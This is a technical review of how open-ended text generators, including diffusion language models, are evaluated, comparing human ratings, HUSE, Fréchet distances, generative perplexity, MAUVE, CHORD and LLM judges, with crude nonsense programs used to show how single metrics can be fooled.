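Most rating studies show people one text at a time. Semeniuta and colleagues point out that such a study measures quality but not coverage, so a generator that produces only a few very good sentences will do well. Franca and Tong put the argument in general form. If s(x) is the score of a text x and G(x) is the probability that the generator produces it, the generator's average score is:

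E[ s(X) ] = Σ G(x) s(x) ≤ max s(x)

An average can't exceed the highest value in it, so a generator gets its best average rating by repeating its highest-rated text. Suppose a generator writes three restaurant reviews equally often, and readers rate them 5, 4 and 3. Its average is 4, but it would be 5 if the generator wrote only the first review. The same holds for any score that averages separate ratings of texts, whether a person or a program rates them, and for win rates against a fixed set of opponents.

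A rater who received many copies of the same review would notice, but couldn't lower the score for it if asked only about fluency. Showing raters several texts at once would help with simple repetition, but they still couldn't tell whether the generator covers the reference corpus in the right proportions, because they don't know what else the generator can produce.

### Combining ratings with the generator's own probabilities

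Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, tried to supply the missing information. Their target is twice the error rate of the ideal classifier that underlies the distributional discrepancy. This equals 1 minus the discrepancy, so a score of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

Suppose real reviews consist of four equally common sentences, and a generator produces only the first. That sentence looks like a normal review, so a reader has no reason to call it fake and is wrong half the time, as with a perfect generator. The ideal classifier labels the first sentence as generated, because the generator produces it four times as often as people do, and labels the other three as real. It is wrong only when a real review is the first sentence, which happens 12.5% of the time, so the score is 0.25.

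For each sentence, this classifier needs only its probability under the generator and its probability in real text. Many language models can compute the first. To estimate the second, Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 crowd workers to rate how typical each sentence was on a scale from 1 to 5. On Reddit comments, the average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence occurred.

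They then plotted 100 real and 100 generated sentences, each by its human rating and its log-probability divided by its length. A simple classifier labelled each sentence as real or generated based on its 16 nearest neighbours in the plot. The score, which they call HUSE, is twice the classifier's error rate. Repeating the procedure with the human ratings alone gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. The diversity score is HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q, so it falls when adding the generator's probabilities makes its sentences easier to identify.

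| Task and generator | Quality (HUSE-Q) | Diversity (HUSE-D) | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences, temperature 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Headlines, temperature 1 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Headlines, temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Chat replies, temperature 1 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Chat replies, temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Story endings, temperature 1 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
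| Story endings copied from training data | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

According to the ratings alone, the less random word choices at the lower temperature made the headlines almost indistinguishable from real ones, as quality rose from 0.58 to 0.92. The combined score fell by half, because the generator had lost much of its variety. (Hashimoto and colleagues print 1.02 as the diversity score for news sentences, but their formula gives 0.98.)

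HUSE requires the probability that a generator assigns to each sentence. Some GANs for text, such as the Conv-LSTM GAN, do not provide this probability, and for diffusion language models it is generally too hard to calculate. HUSE therefore cannot be used on the generators that most need a sample-based score. Comparing one generator with real text also takes 4,000 ratings. A low HUSE shows that a generator's text is far from human writing, but a high HUSE does not prove that it is close, because better information about each sentence might still separate the two.

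### The 2018 ratings beside the distances

Both papers that introduced the text Fréchet distance also collected human ratings. Semeniuta and colleagues took 200 sentences from each model and had three people rate each one from 1 to 5 on how grammatical and understandable it was. Human-written sentences averaged 4.27.

The best SeqGAN had a worse Fréchet distance than the ordinary language model (0.316 against 0.273) but a slightly higher human rating (3.49 ± 0.22 against 3.37 ± 0.08), though the difference in ratings is within the spread. The distances and ratings conflict more clearly for two other GANs. The LeakGAN that used only the generator's state had a worse distance than the SeqGAN with trial continuations (0.385 against 0.348) but a much better rating (3.35 against 2.78).

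Across all nine models, the rank correlation between the Fréchet distance and the human ratings works out to 0.80. It drops to 0.61 without the two GANs whose output was visibly broken. BLEU does far worse, at 0.28 across all nine. The score that best matches the ratings, at 0.97, measures only how predictable the sentences are to a language model trained on real text.

Cífka and colleagues also used 200 sentences per model and three raters each, and asked about fluency. A variational autoencoder scored 3.46 and the ordinary language model 2.69, although the autoencoder had the worse (higher) distance, 0.656 against 0.627. The raters could not have noticed that this autoencoder had probably partly collapsed. Across the nine generators rated, the rank correlation with the ratings is 0.73 for the distance and 0.87 for predictability.

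Predictability probably agrees best in both papers because it ignores diversity, as ratings of single sentences do. A Fréchet distance is supposed to penalise a fluent generator that covers too little of the variety in real text, so it should sometimes contradict such ratings. The ratings are therefore useful for checking whether a metric detects broken text, but much less so for checking whether it balances quality and coverage properly.

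The ratings are also less certain than the averages suggest. Cífka and colleagues report that at least two of the three raters chose the same score for 84% of the items, but three people picking at random from five scores would do so 52% of the time.

The wording of the question also affects how people rate a sentence. The autoencoder's sentence "General Motors has announced a recall of its Sonata sedans" deserves full marks for fluency, but it is factually wrong because Hyundai makes the Sonata.

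### Generative perplexity and four crude programs

Generative perplexity has become the usual score for diffusion language models. If R(X) is the probability that a separate language model gives to a generated text X of L tokens, the formula is:

generative perplexity = exp( E[ −log R(X) ] / L )

The score needs neither human raters nor a reference corpus. Franca and Tong show what is wrong with it by splitting the average into two parts:

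E[ −log R(X) ] = H(G) + KL( G || R )

H(G) is the entropy of the generator's distribution over whole texts, which is high if it produces many different ones. A generator can therefore lower its perplexity by becoming more like R or just by becoming less varied. Suppose R gives three one-word reviews the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A generator that reproduces these probabilities exactly has a perplexity of 2.83, while one that always writes the first review has a better perplexity of 2.

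Researchers usually guard against this by also reporting the entropy within each text. Franca and Tong tested this safeguard with four programs that involve no training and write nonsense:

- Top-k picks every token at random from the 64 most common ones, in proportion to how common they are.
- Mirror does the same with the 5,000 most common tokens until it has half a text, and then repeats that half.
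- Periodic goes through the 400 most common tokens in order, again and again, so all its texts are identical.
- Phrase bank strings together random choices from the 5,000 most common five-token phrases.

On web text, the 12 trained generators had perplexities between 19.3 and 110.5, and real text had 17.1. All four programs fell within the trained generators' range. Periodic scored 19.6, better than all but one trained generator, and its entropy of 5.93 was higher than real text's 5.48. With other list lengths, Periodic reached perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14 at entropies typical of trained generators. Checking entropy would still have made an evaluator suspicious of Phrase bank and Top-k, which had lower entropy than any trained generator.

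Each program had a MAUVE score of at most 0.010 on web text, where the worst trained generator scored 0.307. The other distances separated the programs from the trained generators less consistently. Mirror and Phrase bank both had a lower Fréchet distance than CoBit-M, a trained diffusion model. On a second corpus, of short news texts, Mirror had a lower MMD than seven of the nine trained set-ups. This MMD compared short sequences of characters instead of sentence embeddings, and a program that draws from common tokens reproduces many of those sequences.

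### Nine raters and 35-word openings

Franca and Tong also asked people to compare the 12 trained generators with each other and with real web text. Nine raters saw pairs of anonymous 35-word openings and chose the more fluent, natural and coherent one, or skipped the pair. After removing four flagged answers, the researchers converted the remaining 300 comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Each text source starts at 1,500 and gains more points for beating a higher-rated one.

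The table shows selected results. The LLM judge is Nemotron-3-Ultra, whose ratings are on a different scale. Self-BLEU is high when a generator's texts resemble each other. The last column gives each generator's average rank on six distributional measures, where lower is better.

| Source | Human Elo | LLM judge Elo | Generative perplexity | Self-BLEU | Average distributional rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
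| ELF-M | 1,628 | 1,817 | 22.0 | 0.077 | 5.67 |
| Plaid | 1,594 | 2,026 | 20.7 | 0.051 | 4.00 |
| Real text | 1,555 | 2,553 | 17.1 | 0.050 | – |
| LangFlow | 1,552 | 1,527 | 37.0 | 0.049 | 5.17 |
| Ordinary language model | 1,511 | 1,681 | 35.3 | 0.047 | 2.58 |
| CoBit-M | 1,459 | 1,691 | 19.3 | 0.545 | 12.00 |
| SEDD | 1,349 | 1,477 | 110.0 | 0.037 | 5.33 |
| Periodic | not rated | 679 | 19.6 | 1.000 | 15.08 |

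Two diffusion models, ELF-M and Plaid, got higher Elo ratings than real text, but this does not show that they write better than people. Each source was compared only about 46 times, about four times with each other source. Beating an equally rated opponent was worth 16 points, so ELF-M's 73-point lead over real text amounts to four or five wins. With 46 comparisons, chance alone typically shifts a win rate by about seven percentage points, or about 50 Elo points. Franca and Tong interpret the ratings as broad tiers.

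It matters at least as much that raters saw only short openings, roughly a twentieth of each 1,024-token text. They would not have marked down a generator whose text became incoherent after two sentences. Real text may even have been at a disadvantage, since samples of it can start abruptly. One begins, in lower case, "before I headed out I put the girls in their Vikings jammies".

A second blind study suggests that longer excerpts change the result. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, two annotators compared 60 pairs of human and generated passages of 120 to 190 tokens, ten pairs for each of six generators. They chose the better and more coherent passage or called it a tie. LangFlow had been level with real text in the 35-word comparisons, but here the annotators preferred the human passage in 95% of judgements and never preferred LangFlow's. For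 ELF-L, a larger relative of ELF-M, they preferred the human passage 80% of the time. The studies also differ in their raters, samples and question, and ten pairs per generator is very few. But the gap is wide, and its direction is what one would expect if these models begin well and then drift.

The two annotators gave the same answer for 49 of the 60 pairs (81.7%). Each chose the human passage for 45 pairs, so they would have agreed on about 60% even if their answers had been unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.76), where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

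The annotators disagreed more often when the generated text was better. They differed on 12.5% of the pairs with diffusion and similar models, and on 30% of those with GPT-2. They preferred human passages to GPT-2's by 47.5% to 32.5%, with the rest ties, and the confidence interval for this 15-point margin included zero. Since 20 pairs and two annotators couldn't reliably establish a preference for human writing over that of GPT-2, a model from 2019, ranking today's strongest models by this method will take far more than 60 pairs.

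### CHORD and 3,240 older judgements

Liu and colleagues used this small study to check CHORD, their coherence metric, on text from real generators. CHORD had ranked human text first, the two GPT-2 models second, and the four diffusion and similar models last. The annotators' preferences gave the same three groups, but some older metrics did not. MAUVE scored the diffusion models SEDD and MDLM above both GPT-2 models, though the annotators preferred human passages to MDLM's in every judgement. LangFlow's generative perplexity was 18.98, almost identical to the 18.94 for human text.

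A larger test reused the human judgements that Pillutla and colleagues had collected for the original MAUVE paper. The eight generators were GPT-2 models of four sizes, each sampling either from all words or only from the likelier ones. Raters saw two continuations of the same opening and said which was more interesting, which made more sense and which was more likely to have been written by a human. With human text as a ninth source, there were 36 pairings, and raters judged each 90 times, for 3,240 comparisons in all.

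Liu and colleagues used the answers to each question to rank the eight generators. They then used each metric to score the same 256-token texts that the raters had read, and calculated the rank correlations. For generative perplexity, they used the distance from the value for human text.

| Metric | Interesting | Makes sense | Human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Fréchet BERT Distance | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
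| MMD (MiniLM) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| MAUVE (ELECTRA) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Generative perplexity | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| MAUVE (GPT-2) | 0.00 | −0.19 | −0.21 |

CHORD agrees best with the raters on sense and human-likeness, but its lead is very small. Of the 28 pairs that eight generators form, CHORD ordered 27 as the raters did, and the Fréchet BERT Distance ordered 26. A difference of one pair accounts for the whole gap between 0.98 and 0.93 or 0.95.

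The Fréchet BERT Distance does well here even though it failed to detect contradictions in the edited passages. Small and large GPT-2 models evidently differ in ways that almost any reasonable metric can detect. The test confirms that CHORD follows human preferences, but it gives little reason to choose CHORD over simpler metrics, and the evidence for that choice comes from the edited passages.

MAUVE's result with GPT-2 embeddings looks very poor, but it comes from these short texts. Liu and colleagues found that its scores for the eight generators were so close that small fluctuations could reorder them. The original MAUVE paper, which used longer texts and larger samples, reported a strong correlation with human judgements.

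### LLM judges as substitutes for readers

Franca and Tong had four language models compare generators in 16,560 matches, because such models can read full texts cheaply. The judges were Nemotron-3-Ultra, DeepSeek, GPT-5.4 Nano and MiniMax-M3. In each match, a judge received two anonymous texts and could prefer one, call both good or call both bad. Each judge assessed every pair in both orders, because models may favour the text that comes first.

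The judges differed most in how often they picked a winner. Nemotron gave a tie in 22% of comparisons, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Nano in 58%, and MiniMax-M3 in 93%, nearly always because it judged both texts bad. Ties pull ratings together, so MiniMax-M3's ratings for all the generated text lay between 1,469 and 1,532. It placed the nonsense from Top-k above nearly all the trained generators, while the other three judges placed all four crude programs below every trained generator. Someone who tried only MiniMax-M3 might have concluded that LLM judges do not work.

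Nemotron agreed best with the human raters, with a rank correlation of 0.67 across the 12 trained generators. With so few generators, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.9. The comparison is also uneven, because Nemotron was given whole texts and the raters saw only openings. This difference may explain why every LLM judge ranked real text first by a wide margin, while the raters ranked it third.

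Franca and Tong prefer such a judge to generative perplexity because it rates quality directly, but in their own figures generative perplexity agrees with the human ratings about as well as Nemotron does. Its rank correlation with those ratings, calculated in the same way, is 0.66. Among the trained generators, Nemotron and generative perplexity also agree closely, with a correlation of 0.90. The judge's clear advantage is that it gives nonsense a low rating. Periodic has the second-best perplexity of any generator but the worst Nemotron rating.

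An LLM judge that rates each text separately cannot detect a lack of variety. Nemotron, one such judge, ranked CoBit-M third among the generators, just above the ordinary language model, even though CoBit-M's texts closely resemble one another. Their Self-BLEU is 0.545, compared with 0.050 for real text, and CoBit-M came last among the trained generators on the distributional measures. People also ranked it low, but repetitiveness can't have been the reason, since they saw only pairs of short openings.

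### Why one number is not enough

The human ratings and the distributional measures largely disagree about these 12 generators, with a rank correlation of only about 0.20 between the human Elo and the average distributional rank. Part of the disagreement is noise, and part comes from comparing 35-word openings with whole texts. The rest is expected, because the human ratings concern the quality of single texts, while the distributional measures concern the collection.

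Franca and Tong tested ELF-M, the raters' favourite, by training one compression program on real text and another on ELF-M's output, then measuring how many extra bits each needed to encode the other's text. The program trained on real text needed only 0.050 extra bits per byte for ELF-M's text, so locally that text looks realistic. The program trained on ELF-M needed 0.181 for real text, which suggests that ELF-M leaves out much of the variety in real writing. Plaid's two figures were almost equal, at 0.075 and 0.085. The programs use only the two or three preceding characters, so the test doesn't measure coherence, but it does reveal a fault that readers of openings could not have found.

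A generator can also improve on one kind of measure while getting worse on the other. When CoBit-M and another version of ELF ran for more steps, their generative perplexity fell below that of real text, while their energy distance from real text kept rising. By perplexity alone, both would have seemed to improve, but CoBit-M's texts became more alike, and ELF's repeated more words within each text.

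Franca and Tong therefore recommend reporting an LLM judge's rating together with two measures of variety and several distributional distances based on different features. The first measure of variety is the entropy within each text. The second measures how much the first token varies across texts, does the same for the second token and so on, and averages the results. Periodic scores 0 on the second measure because all its texts are the same.

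Even the combination can miss a flaw. Mirror passes both checks on variety because its texts differ from one another and use many words, and the only sign of a problem is the repeated half. Dividing generative perplexity by the exponential of the position-by-position entropy removes the reward for writing the same text every time, but it gives Mirror a better score than any of the trained diffusion models.

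Reporting more measures also makes it easier to pick a flattering one. On web text, four generators each came first on at least one of the six distributional measures, so four research groups could have claimed the best result. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the measures before seeing the scores and then publishing every score. Franca and Tong add a quick test for any new metric: whether it ranks programs like Periodic and Mirror last.
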